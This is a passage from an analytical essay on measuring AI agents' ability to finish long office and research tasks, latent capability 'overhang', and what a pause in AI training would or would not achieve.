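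The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The ability was latent if the intervention was something a harness could supply, such as a reminder to run the tests, but not if the researcher had to point out that the whole approach was wrong. OpenAI could test for latent abilities by rerunning a sample of failed tasks with a clearer request, then with more context and attempts, and then with a newer model.

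An 80% standard also makes the measured task length very sensitive to failures unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of requests fail because of a broken tool or a missing permission. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest, which it may manage only on very short tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect from the OpenAI figure, so the adjusted figure depends on how well he estimated the effect.

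Another reason to be careful with the exact minutes is that difficulty may not rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. If office tasks behave the same way, a small gain in reliability could move the horizon from 9 minutes to 30, and the difference between Google and OpenAI means little. But then the horizon should also have passed through this range quickly, and Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Either office tasks follow a different curve, or something other than length is holding reliability down.

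Naam's claim that the gap is widening depends on the 80% standard. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks tell a different story:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents' success rate fell by about 11 points with each doubling in task length. If that pattern held for longer tasks, they would complete about 24% of tasks of 8 to 16 hours, roughly their success rate on tasks of 2 to 4 hours in March. The task length they could handle at that success rate would have grown fourfold in seven months, doubling every three and a half months. This extrapolation is crude, but the growth it implies is no slower than the benchmark trend. The agents seem to be getting much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but improving only slowly at finishing short ones nearly every time.

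Some of that improvement may not be real. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they have learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't changed. That would still be a gain from better use, but it would be weak evidence of how much of a researcher's whole job an agent can do.

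### If training stopped

The size of the overhang also affects what a pause in AI development would achieve. If every company stopped training today, people would keep finding new prompts and harnesses, spending more on each task and trying unsolved problems. Davidson and colleagues note that a wide range of people can afford to do this work, so a limit on large training runs would not stop it.

Mollick thinks large changes are coming whatever happens to future models. He considers GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". He had Astra turn Zork, a text-only game from 1977, into a 3D adventure. He also had Fable 5.1 reconstruct Umberto Eco's library from videos and catalogues, and it placed about 5,000 identified books in the reconstruction. He estimates that each project would have taken people weeks.

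These projects show that present models can do a great deal when a skilled user chooses the tasks and spots the errors. They are weaker evidence about the economy, because a wrong book on a virtual shelf harms nobody, and OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Much of the change that Mollick expects would come from closing the adoption gap, which depends on how quickly people and firms learn to supervise the models. That learning would continue during a pause in training, but it could take many years.

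How much a pause would hold back abilities depends on which training it covers. OpenAI has suggested log-perplexity as a basis for common limits, but Zvi objects that a measure of pretraining misses "at least half the picture". OpenAI's own history supports him, since so much of its progress before 2026 came from reinforcement learning that a ban on better base models in 2023 might have changed surprisingly little before 2026. If a pause also covered reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the only remaining ways to gain abilities would be prompts, harnesses, larger budgets and new problems. These might be worth up to about a year of ordinary progress on checkable tasks, based on the evidence from ARC-AGI-2 and the guess of six to twelve months for huge budgets. There is hardly any basis for an estimate for messy tasks.

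An older argument against pausing AI development is that progress would jump when the pause ended. Suppose training computation normally grows fourfold a year, and companies pause for two years while factories keep making chips. When the pause ends, a developer could immediately train a model with 16 times the computation. Developers would skip the intermediate models, from which testers might have learned what to look for.

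The jump after a pause would mostly return developers to where they would have been without the pause, so the pause still delays each level of ability. Chip production might also slow if nobody could train on the chips, although demand for running existing models would keep much of it going. Governments could require companies to scale up in steps after the pause, which would remove the jump while keeping the delay.

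A narrower pause that stops work only on the newest model may speed up work on other models, including the search for abilities they already have. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models because of their possible cyber abilities. In the following week, the computation these models used in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Other models had been using roughly three times as much, so a 17% rise in their use made up for about 85% of the fall.

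Searching existing models for undiscovered abilities during a pause in training could make the pause safer or more dangerous. Testers would have time to find out what those models can do before a stronger one arrives, which they rarely have now. But people would also develop harnesses and prompts during the pause, and the next model could use them from its first day.
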